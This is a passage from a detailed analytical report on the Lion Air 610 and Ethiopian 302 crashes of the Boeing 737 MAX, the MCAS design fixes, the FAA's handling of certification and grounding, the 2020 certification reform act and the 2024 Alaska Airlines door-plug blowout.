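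KNKT could not establish why the captain said nothing about the trim. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, or he may have expected the first officer to feel that trim was needed. Neither the airline nor Indonesian rules required a pilot to describe how the aircraft was handling when handing over control. The first officer's training records noted repeated difficulty with manual flying, which Lion Air had addressed with extra briefings and practice.

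### The nine contributing factors

KNKT listed nine contributing factors. It defined a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. It put the factors in chronological order, not in order of importance, and warned against reading its report as a finding of blame. They can also be grouped by the party in the best position to prevent each one:

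| Party | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Boeing, with the FAA as certifier | 1. Wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions |
| | 2. Approval of a single sensor on the basis of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the cockpit alerts |
| | 3. A design that made MCAS vulnerable to one bad sensor |
| | 4. No guidance on MCAS, or fuller guidance on using trim, in manuals and training |
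| | 5. An AOA Disagree alert that did not work |
| Xtra Aerospace | 6. A calibration error that the repair firm did not detect |
| Lion Air's maintenance company | 7. An installation test that may not have been done properly and did not reveal the error |
| The previous crew | 8. No record of the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist |
| The accident crew, Lion Air's training and air traffic control | 9. Failure to manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls, partly because of weaknesses already seen in training |

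At the press conference the investigators made a stronger claim. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, citing the New York Times, quotes the investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been missing. Karmini and Mason, in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, give a more cautious version: "maybe the accident wouldn't have happened".

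The cautious version is closer to KNKT's definition, which requires only that a factor raised the risk. It also fits the evidence better. A correctly calibrated sensor would have prevented the false activation that morning, but a working AOA Disagree alert would only have made it more likely that someone found the fault. The list also doesn't show how responsibility is divided. Five of the nine factors concern Boeing and the FAA, but two of those five describe the same decision to rely on one sensor.

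### Whether the previous flight proves the aircraft was controllable

The two crews had the same aircraft, the same bad sensor and the same lack of information about MCAS, but only the first landed safely. The different outcomes do not by themselves show that the second crew simply failed to do what the first had done, although Code7700's *case study lion air 610*, written for pilots, says the accident flight appears to be a simple case of a runaway stabilizer.

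There is good evidence that the aircraft could be flown. In simulator sessions in December 2018, the investigating team found that it stayed controllable as long as the pilot countered MCAS with the trim switches, and that the runaway stabilizer checklist solved the problem. The accident captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet for more than five minutes without using the checklist.

But the previous crew had several advantages. Their captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor. He handed control early to the pilot whose instruments were working, which left him free to watch the stabilizer. On flight 610 the captain kept flying with the bad display for ten minutes. The previous crew also made an urgency call, and the controller let them keep flying straight ahead. A third pilot was watching the flight path. Some of these advantages came from better decisions that the accident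 crew could also have made, though the third pilot was there by luck.

The failure was also hard to recognise as a runaway stabilizer because MCAS kept stopping and starting again, whereas a typical runaway is continuous. The noise of the stick shaker may have covered the sound of the trim wheel turning.

The previous flight shows that a crew could save the aircraft, but not that Boeing was right to rely on crews to do so. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and deal with it within seconds. Both crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds, but the crew of the previous flight still needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and the help of a third pilot to use the cutout switches.

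## Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and the decision to keep the fleet flying

When Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had known for four months that one bad sensor could make MCAS lower the nose repeatedly. They had sent airlines a procedure for stopping MCAS and were relying on pilots to follow it until Boeing finished new software. The pilots of flight 302 cut power to the stabilizer about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, far sooner than the Lion Air crew who had survived the same fault, but the aircraft still crashed.

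### A procedure without a name

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for their pilots' manuals. The bulletin, as quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, warned that false angle of attack data could make the trim system lower the nose in bursts of up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but it might start again five seconds after they released them, and it would keep recurring until they turned the trim system off with both cutout switches. The bulletin described MCAS's behavior accurately but did not name the software or explain its purpose. It told pilots to use the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer.

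Boeing also listed nine possible effects of a bad reading, including a stick shaker activating on one side, airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed, a heavy control column, and an autopilot that would not engage or that disconnected by itself.

The FAA made the procedure compulsory the next day with an emergency airworthiness directive. Its engineers had mentioned MCAS in a draft, but the agency took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA after the second crash, explained to Congress that the name did not appear in pilots' documents and might have confused a crew in an emergency. He said it was more important for pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer than to troubleshoot MCAS.

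Pilots first read a directive on the ground, where they have time to learn how a fault behaves. Endsley, the human factors specialist, told Congress that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS and required no training. She also thought its long list of symptoms would not help pilots identify the fault, because a false MCAS activation looks quite different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer.

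Boeing finally named MCAS on 10 November, in a message to airlines, many of which had been asking for more information. The message described when the software activated, how far and fast it moved the stabilizer, and how it could activate repeatedly. Most MAX pilots and airlines had not heard of MCAS before.

On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official called MCAS "a little bit of software". He disputed that a single failure could defeat it, because Boeing counted the trained pilot as part of the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known the software was on the aircraft. The Boeing official expected a fix in perhaps six weeks, but Boeing still hadn't delivered it when Flight 302 crashed 15 weeks after the meeting.

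### The FAA's estimate of further accidents

On 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated how many accidents MCAS would cause if Boeing never changed it. The agency used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which in outline works like this:

1. Engineers estimate how often the fault will occur over the life of the fleet.
2. They multiply this by the chance that the fault ends in an accident.
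3. They multiply the number of accidents by the number of people each would kill.

The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years. It assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated without cause. It also assumed that an accident would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. From these assumptions, it estimated more than 15 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths, or about one accident every two years.

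House staff present this total as a warning that the FAA ignored. The total is alarming, but it covers 30 years without a repair to MCAS. The FAA had already decided to require a new design and expected to have it by July 2019. The risk until then is more relevant, and it can be estimated roughly from the same numbers. One accident every two years among 4,800 aircraft is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If deliveries had continued at the same pace, the fleet would have grown from about 280 aircraft in early December to about 500 in July, and would have flown some 230 aircraft-years. That puts the chance of an accident before the repair at a little over 2 percent.

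Even this estimated risk was high by certification standards. If each aircraft flew 4,000 hours a year, the estimate implied one accident in about 38 million hours, a rate about 26 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. Regulators accept a higher risk for a short time while a repair is being prepared, so an official who believed the estimate could have defended letting the aircraft fly.

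The estimate's weak point was its assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle a false MCAS activation. By December, two crews had faced one, and one had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the same arithmetic would predict about one accident by July. Two crews are far too few to establish a rate, and neither had seen the directive. But the estimate also fitted the fleet's short history badly. In the 17 months before the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet grew from zero to about 240 aircraft, so it could not have flown more than 340 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of an accident in that time was below 4 percent. The estimate was therefore plausible only if the Lion Air crash had been bad luck or if the directive had made pilots much more reliable, and nobody had tested the directive's effect on pilots.

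### Why the FAA let the aircraft fly

The FAA presented the estimate on 11 December to a review board at its Seattle certification office. It is not known how far up the agency the estimate went. The FAA refused to tell the House committee who had known about it at the time. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, although he believed his staff had used the method correctly.

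Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air accident. But in later written answers, he said that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the time it issued the directive it had decided MCAS needed a design change.

Bahrami gave a more convincing reason when House staff asked whether several discoveries after the Lion Air crash had worried him, including the single sensor and the AOA Disagree alert that did not work. He said they had not, because the cockpit's design was based on pilots intervening. He had described the Lion Air crash to two committee leaders as a "one-off" on 14 February 2019, less than a month before the second crash.

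Boeing had relied on the same assumption about pilots when it rated a false activation as major. The FAA relied on it again in the directive and in the risk estimate. If pilots were less reliable than Boeing and the FAA believed, all three would fail together, even though they looked like separate safeguards.

The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019. A draft dated 8 February found no violation by Boeing, though it suggested improvements, and the agency never finished it. Meanwhile, Boeing proposed Level A training on the revised MCAS, which means pilots would learn about it by reading. On 1 March, the head of the FAA's training board replied that he doubted this would be enough but was willing to test the proposal. He scheduled simulator tests for 13 March in Miami.

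Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. Ethiopian Airlines received one of them on 15 November, 17 days after the Lion Air crash, and flew it as flight 302.

### What reached the pilots

The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the captain took the computer-based course on the differences between the MAX and the earlier 737 in July 2018. His last simulator session was on 1 October, four weeks before the Lion Air crash, so he never practised the instructions issued after the crash in a simulator. The first officer passed a simulator check on 3 December and qualified to fly as a first officer on 1 February.

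Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions to its pilots through Logipad, an electronic document system. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had told airlines to pass on the instructions but had not required formal training. According to the aircraft's maintenance records, the airline complied with the directive by revising the flight manual.

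France's air accident bureau, the BEA, took part in the investigation and objected to the airline's reliance on Logipad because the airline could not use it to tell whether pilots had read and understood the material. This is a reasonable criticism of the airline, but it applies equally to the FAA's directive, which an airline could satisfy without training anyone.

The pilots seem to have known the main instruction. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches soon after the second MCAS activation, and the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the crew knew the procedure.

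### From takeoff to the first activation

The aircraft began its takeoff at 8:37:51 local time with the captain flying. At 8:38:44, just after it left the ground, the two angle of attack readings diverged. The left reading rose to 74.5 degrees, covering the last 39 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and continued almost to the end of the flight. His airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's.

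At this point, according to the BEA, the crew should have followed two procedures. The stall warning procedure required them to disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, and lower the nose. The unreliable airspeed procedure also required both to be off, with the nose at 10 degrees and the engines at 80 percent. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on, and he tried three times to engage the autopilot.

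The third attempt to engage the autopilot worked, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. But the false reading made the autopilot's calculated minimum speed much too high, so it lowered the nose to gain speed. The captain then ordered the flaps up. At 8:39:56, about half a minute after it was engaged, the autopilot disconnected by itself while the aircraft was descending.

The captain broke procedure by trying to use the autopilot. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, and Boeing had put the words "During Manual Flight Only" in the title of its bulletin. A pilot who remembered that title could have seen the autopilot as a way to avoid the fault, although Boeing had also listed an autopilot that would not engage as a sign of a bad sensor. There is no direct evidence that the captain reasoned this way, and the BEA thought his early attempts might be a sign of rising stress.

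The false reading also affected the engines. The computer that normally controls the autothrottle detected a mismatch between the left and right airspeed readings and stopped sending valid commands. The crew received no alert, and the engines stayed at takeoff power. The pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back by hand at any time, but they did not.

### The four activations

The conditions for MCAS to activate were all met once the flaps finished retracting. On the cockpit trim scale, where lower numbers are further nose-down, the setting had been 5.6 at takeoff and was 4.6 just before MCAS activated.

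| MCAS starts | What MCAS did | What the crew did | Trim setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | Trimmed nose-down for 9 seconds | Captain pulled back, then trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | Trimmed nose-down for about 7 seconds | Captain trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, and the crew cut the power | 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | Sent a command that had no effect | Both pilots pulled back | 2.3 |
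| 8:43:21 | Trimmed nose-down for about 5 seconds | Both pilots pulled back | 1.0 |

After the captain's trim input stopped the second MCAS activation, the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain told him to go ahead. The crew probably moved them at about 8:40:38. When MCAS activated a third time, the stabilizer did not move, which shows that the switches had worked.

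But the cutout switches also stopped the pilots from trimming electrically, and the stabilizer was still more than two degrees further nose-down than before MCAS first activated. The captain's second trim input had cancelled the second activation, but he had left most of the first uncorrected. At the usual electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, he would have needed to trim for roughly another 12 seconds to return the stabilizer to its earlier position of 4.6.

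For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both of them pulled and fell when only one did. The aircraft climbed to 6,200 feet above the airfield, but it was also accelerating. At 8:41:21 it passed 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and the overspeed warning started. The captain now had contradictory warnings, a stick shaker for flying too slow and the overspeed warning for flying too fast. This may be one reason neither pilot reduced power, although both called out the speed.

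### Why the crew could not trim by hand

At 8:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. Within about ten seconds he reported that this did not work either.

The trim wheel turns a screw that tilts the stabilizer, and the person turning it has to overcome the force of the air on the tail. For a given position of the tail surfaces, that force grows with the square of the speed. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots when MCAS first activated and 367 knots just before the crew restored power, so the force nearly doubled. Pulling back on the column also made the wheel harder to turn, because the raised elevators put more load on the stabilizer. The pilots could have reduced that load by letting go of the column for a moment, but then the nose would have dropped.

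The crew therefore needed to slow down or trim electrically before using the cutout switches. The BEA blamed the combination of high thrust and insufficient trim for unmanageable forces on both the control column and the manual trim wheel. The wheel could work in better conditions, as the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had shown by trimming by hand for more than an hour after a similar fault.

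At 8:43:04 the captain said the pitch was not enough and then told the first officer to "put them up". The cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. The crew tried the autopilot again and made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric trim, which shows the motor had power.

Restoring power went against the procedure, but it also gave the crew a way to recover if the motor could still move the stabilizer against the load. Holding the trim switch would then have raised the nose and kept MCAS from interfering. They released the switch, and MCAS started again about five seconds later. It moved the stabilizer only 1.3 degrees, but the aircraft was already far out of trim and flying very fast. The nose dropped, and the pilots could not raise it, though they pulled with up to 180 pounds of force. The recordings stopped at 8:43:44, when the aircraft was more than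 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots.

### What the investigators disagreed about

The Ethiopian bureau named one probable cause, "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", which it called unrecoverable. Its ten contributing factors also concerned MCAS, its design and Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

The NTSB accepted that MCAS had played this role but held, in comments quoted by Aviation Week, that "appropriate crew management" under the existing procedures would have allowed the crew to recover the aircraft. It pointed out that they had made little use of electric trim. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for uncommanded trim, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

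The BEA concentrated on the roughly 75 seconds between the first stick shaker warning and the first MCAS activation. It argued that the crew's actions and poor coordination in that period helped cause the accident. The first officer seemed overwhelmed from the start, and the two pilots never discussed what was wrong with the aircraft.

The Ethiopian investigators replied, in effect, that the failure made this predictable. They wrote that a very unusual situation can lead to "a total loss of understanding", and that the stick shaker and inconsistent instruments had seriously disrupted the pilots' teamwork. They also noted that Boeing's recommended stall training did not cover a stall warning just after takeoff.

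The agencies disagreed about what the pilots had seen. The Ethiopian investigators contended that the messages warning of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings never appeared. The flight recorder does not record these messages, but the BEA and the NTSB relied on calculations and simulator tests showing that they should have appeared. Neither pilot mentioned them, so the BEA concluded that the crew probably had not noticed them. That seems more likely than a second, unrelated fault in the displays. It also supports the Ethiopians' broader argument, because an alert is of little use if a busy crew does not notice it.

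The dispute became unusually public when the NTSB (2022) published the current version of its comments on the final report itself. Countries that take part in an investigation can ask for their comments to be appended to the report, but the Ethiopian bureau had only linked to an outdated version of the US comments. The NTSB also accused the bureau of leaving key statements out of the cockpit transcript that the whole investigation team had prepared. The BEA similarly regretted the removal of passages that showed the first officer's difficulties.

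These omissions are a good reason to distrust the Ethiopian account of how the crew performed. The bureau answers to the same government that owns the airline, and airline staff advised the investigation. The NTSB was examining an American product, but it had already criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019. The BEA had less obvious reason to protect Boeing, since Airbus is based in France, and it still found that the crew had contributed to the crash.

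The American and French position is therefore the better account of what happened on the flight, but it does little to justify Boeing's design. The fact that a crew could have recovered does not show that crews usually would have. The NTSB made this point in its comments when it wrote that a design must account for "expected human behavior".

### A bird or an electrical fault

The Ethiopian bureau blamed the false reading on electrical problems that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft. It argued that these problems had made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the false reading. It pointed to earlier faults on the same aircraft, including fluctuating altitude and vertical speed readings in December 2018, a fault in the auxiliary power unit three days before the crash and a dead power outlet in the cockpit.

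The NTSB (2023) called this finding unsupported by the evidence. It concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The BEA agreed, citing wind tunnel tests and modelling in which the sensor's manufacturer found that only an impact could have produced the recorded data. Investigators had presented these results in Addis Ababa in September 2019.

An anti-ice warning came on four seconds after the readings separated, and the crew later traced it to the left vane. Either a heater failure or a bird strike could explain the warning, because a bird that broke off the vane would also have broken the heater's wires. A bird strike seems more likely because the reading jumped by 39 degrees in less than a second. An unheated vane might ice up in cold cloud, but flight 302 took off on a clear day. The earlier instrument faults had not come back after repairs.

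An electrical fault introduced during production would have made Boeing's factory partly responsible. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager there, had warned Boeing's chief executive in December 2018 and its board in February 2019 that rushed production might have left defects in the aircraft. The board did not reply. Pierson had good reason to want an inquiry, but House staff found no evidence that the problems he described had contributed to either crash.

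The cause of the sensor failure matters much less for judging MCAS than the fact that it would act on a single sensor's reading, because Boeing could not have prevented every sensor failure. The Lion Air sensor was probably miscalibrated, and the one on Flight 302 probably hit a bird.

### Whether the procedure gave the crew control

The NTSB objected to the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked documentation about MCAS, noting that Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the accident. The objection is fair, and it makes flight 302 a better test of a written procedure than either Lion Air flight, because its pilots had received instructions and had the stabilizer trim cutout switches needed to follow them.

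The procedure let the crew stop MCAS but did not give them enough control to undo the trim it had already applied. To succeed, they had to use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting power to the trim motor, then keep the aircraft slow enough to turn the trim wheel by hand. A pilot who knew only that the cutout switches would stop the stabilizer from moving might use them as soon as possible, which is roughly what this crew did.

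The crew also had to pick this procedure out from the others. The stick shaker meant they should lower the nose, while the ground proximity warning meant they should pull up. The runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed checklists both began with turning off the autopilot and autothrottle, so following either would have helped with the speed. The crew had several minutes to reduce power, and the BEA is right to fault them for not doing so.

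Simulator crews who later tried the scenario found it natural to keep trimming until the column felt light, but they knew they were taking part in an investigation, and they recognised that pilots rarely need to do this in normal flight. A short simulator session before the accident could have given the captain the same experience, and perhaps shown him how stiff the trim wheel becomes at high speed. The written instructions, which the Lion Air crews did not have, were better than nothing but a poor substitute for practice. The FAA had no evidence that 99 pilots in 100 could follow them.

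### The order in which regulators grounded the aircraft

At the time of the second crash, 59 airlines had 387 MAX aircraft, 74 of them in the United States. The regulator that had certified the aircraft was among the last to ground it:

- **11 March.** China grounded the MAX. The FAA told other regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions and let the aircraft keep flying.
- **12 March.** By the end of the day, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had also grounded it. So had airlines in several other countries, including Brazil, India and South Korea. That evening, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that a review had found "no systemic performance issues".
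- **13 March.** Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed at 3:00 p.m. Washington time.

The FAA changed its mind after an urgent call that Boeing requested that morning. Investigators had not yet read the flight recorders, but Boeing overlaid the tracks of the two flights to show Bahrami how similar they were. It also reported that a part from the wreckage showed the flaps were retracted, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami told House staff that he then walked to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet.

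Elwell had complained the evening before that no other regulator had given the FAA data to justify a grounding. This was true, but the other regulators wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that it was not. The FAA's own risk estimate implied only about a 1 percent chance that MCAS would cause another accident between early December and 10 March. If there was a serious possibility that it had just caused one, the FAA could no longer rely on that estimate to keep the aircraft in service.

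## What changed in the aircraft and the law afterwards

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, provided that airlines installed new software and retrained their pilots. On 27 December the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law and changed how the FAA could delegate work to manufacturers. The changes to the aircraft would almost certainly have prevented both accidents. There is less evidence about the effects of the act because the act deals mainly with new designs, which take years to certify.

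### How Boeing repaired MCAS

In its review after the accidents, the FAA identified seven safety issues that Boeing, its suppliers and the airlines had to resolve:

| Problem | Change | Who gained control |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acted on one bad sensor | Software compares both vanes | Boeing's software now catches the error, a job previously left to pilots |
| MCAS restarted after each correction | It acts once each time the angle of attack goes too high | Pilots, whose corrections now last |
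| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the elevators can still control the nose | Pilots |
| Crews could not manage the false alarms and moving stabilizer | Eight revised checklists and new training | Pilots |
| The AOA Disagree alert did not work on most aircraft | It works on every MAX | Pilots and mechanics |
| A rare computer fault could run the stabilizer | The two flight control computers check each other | Boeing's software, so safety no longer depends on a quick crew |
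| A repair firm and an airline missed a miscalibrated sensor | An extra check after repair and a test on every aircraft | Repair firms and airlines |

The new software prevents MCAS from activating if readings from the two vanes differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and about 60 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, so MCAS would have stayed off on all of them. With only two vanes, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it can't just use the correct reading. Turning MCAS off is reasonable because the aircraft met the stall rules without it in the FAA's later tests.

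Comparing the vanes would not help if both gave the same false reading, for instance because both had iced up. The limits on MCAS's movements are meant for such cases. After one activation, it can't act again until the angle of attack falls again. Under the old design, two uncorrected activations could make the column too heavy to move. Now a crew that never touched the trim switches should still be able to hold the nose up with the column.

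Boeing and the FAA discovered the computer fault only when they reviewed the safety of the whole system after the crashes. The fault was extremely unlikely, but if it occurred, the crew would have had to act in time to land safely. Boeing had also relied on crews acting promptly with MCAS. This time the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a checklist, a bigger change of principle than any of the repairs to MCAS itself.

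The FAA delegated none of the findings on the MCAS changes to Boeing. By August 2020, more than 40 of its engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the review, most of them on this one function. But the FAA still relied heavily on Boeing's data. It had analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and carried out only about 50 hours of its own.

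### What pilots and mechanics gained

The FAA required MAX pilots to train in a full flight simulator before they flew the aircraft again. Boeing had assured airlines for years that this would never be necessary. In the simulator, pilots had to deal with a false angle of attack reading during takeoff and practise turning the trim wheel by hand. The crew of flight 302 had discovered only during the emergency that they could not turn the wheel.

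The training is more useful now that the software has changed. A pilot may forget a simulator session after a few years, or remember it too slowly. Under the original design, that could have been fatal. On the repaired aircraft, a false reading causes confusing alarms but does not move the stabilizer.

Collins, the sensor's manufacturer, added a final independent check to its repair manual to catch errors like the one Xtra Aerospace had probably introduced. Airlines also had to test both sensors on each aircraft before it returned to service, using a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle. The engineer in Denpasar had not had this fixture. But the test covered only the sensors installed at the time. If an airline replaces one later, it again relies on the repair firm to check the sensor and on a mechanic to do the installation test properly.

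### What Canada and Europe added

Canada and the European Union let the MAX return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed the flight controls itself and flown its own tests. In the past, it would have relied more on the FAA's findings.

The Canadian and European regulators gave crews a way to silence a false stick shaker, which the FAA had not required. Canada's regulator argued that the constant noise and vibration made it harder for pilots to keep flying safely, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). At first, pilots had to pull a circuit breaker to stop it, but Boeing has since designed a switch. A crew might silence a genuine stall warning, so pilots need to work out which readings they can trust before silencing it.

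EASA also wanted a third source of angle of attack data, so that the aircraft could identify the faulty vane. Boeing wrote five software monitors instead of adding another vane. A working vane behaves predictably at certain points in a flight, and the monitors look for departures from this. As the nose rises at takeoff, for example, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle, and it should settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A bird strike may make the vane's reading jump very high and cut the current to its heater. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its reading or substitutes a default value. The pilots' displays then show "AOA FAIL" and identify the left or right vane.

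These checks match the two accidents closely. The miscalibrated Lion Air vane could hardly have settled near zero, and the failure on flight 302 looked like the bird strike case. Boeing also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737, and reports that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in them. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure airlines have already seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a similar test.

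### What the 2020 act changed about certification

Under the act, a manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls or change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. It must explain what the system is for and how it can fail, and disclose any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it. Both requirements cover MCAS. Boeing could not comply today by describing MCAS as an addition to speed trim and leaving the details in internal documents.

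The manufacturer must also report later changes that would materially alter what it has told the FAA. Boeing could say in its defence that some FAA flight test staff had known about the 2016 redesign of MCAS. That defence is much harder to use when the manufacturer must submit the information formally.

The act also limits delegation. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it lets the company's representatives judge whether a critical design feature complies. A feature is critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. MCAS would have qualified because Boeing rated a runaway in a wind-up turn as hazardous. Had Boeing rated every MCAS failure as major, the limit might not have applied. The manufacturer's initial severity rating therefore still affects how closely the FAA examines a feature, although the duty to disclose systems that act without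 a pilot's command applies whatever the rating.

Congress also told the FAA to write new rules for safety assessments. Manufacturers would have to consider the effect of a failure on the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment whenever they changed the design. They would have to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. Boeing had fallen short on each of these points with MCAS, though mostly without breaking the rules of the time.

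For the authorized representatives, the act made three main changes:

- The FAA must approve each new representative at a manufacturer of large airliners. Before, the company could choose its own.
- Representatives may speak directly to FAA staff, and the FAA assigns advisers to them. Boeing's earlier procedures had steered most questions through the company first.
- A supervisor who interferes with a representative's work for the FAA breaks the law and can face a civil penalty.

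In 2024 the U.S. Congress renewed parts of the act and added a section on training representatives. The FAA told legislators that this training would be annual.

### The compromise on crew alerts

The 2020 act originally gave manufacturers two years to get FAA certification for any airliner that, like the MAX, had no modern crew-alerting system. Boeing missed the deadline with the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, the shortest and longest versions. It argued that giving these two a different alerting system would create a safety problem, because pilots would have to move between different cockpits.

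In December 2022, Congress limited the alerting requirement to airliners whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). This let the MAX 7 and MAX 10 keep the older alerting arrangement. In exchange, every MAX must eventually have the enhanced angle of attack system and a way to turn off false stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents.

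The deadlines depended on when the FAA approved the MAX 10, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it did so on 20 October 2026. From October 2027, a newly built MAX can't receive an airworthiness certificate without these features. From October 2029, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash, airlines can't fly older ones that lack them. The FAA plans to monitor the work on aircraft registered in the United States, so regulators elsewhere will probably have to check their own fleets.

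Ryan calls the MAX 10 the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements. That is fair for the law as it stood in 2026, but by then Congress had removed the requirement that would have changed the cockpit most. The compromise works well for a faulty angle-of-attack vane, because the aircraft should produce fewer false alarms and the crew can silence the worst of them. It would help less when several alerts have another cause.

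### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. The crew landed safely, and seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, and the aircraft left the factory without the bolts. In June 2025 the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its workers well enough for them to consistently follow its process for removing parts. It said the FAA's poor surveillance and audit planning contributed, because the agency had not made Boeing correct repeated breaches of that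 process.

MCAS was a dangerous design that Boeing built correctly, whereas the factory had not built the Alaska aircraft to its approved design. The FAA approves a design with a type certificate, a manufacturer's factory system with a production certificate, and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. More disclosure about uncommanded flight controls would not have led the factory to reinstall the missing bolts.

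The door plug blowout is therefore a poor test of the 2020 act's design provisions, but a better test of its requirement that the FAA make manufacturers adopt safety management systems. These are formal methods of finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. Boeing already had a voluntary system, which the NTSB found inadequate. The FAA did not issue the required rule until April 2024, three months after the blowout.

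The accident also suggests that taking work away from Boeing and giving it to the FAA is not enough to make aircraft safe. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) instead lists this loss among the consequences of the blowout. The Alaska aircraft was delivered in October 2023, so the FAA had issued its certificate. By the time an inspector does the final checks, cabin panels cover the plug, and a missing bolt is easy to overlook when no paperwork shows that anyone has touched the plug.

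### How the FAA returned authority to Boeing

After the blowout, the FAA controlled how fast Boeing could build the MAX and then gradually gave back the work of certifying finished aircraft:

- **January 2024.** The FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month.
- **May 2025.** It renewed Boeing's ODA, which covers design work as well as finished aircraft, for three years.
- **September 2025.** It sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations, including some connected with the door plug, as AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported. The FAA (2025) also announced that Boeing would issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.
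- **Later in 2025.** It raised the production cap to 42 a month.
- **May 2026.** It backed an increase to 47, according to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.
- **20 July 2026.** Boeing resumed issuing the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

The FAA based the July decision on eight months of results from the alternating weeks, which showed much the same production quality whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates. The agency also said its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they might find problems sooner. The door plug failure supports that argument, because an inspector could have found the missing bolts much more easily before the cabin panels went on.

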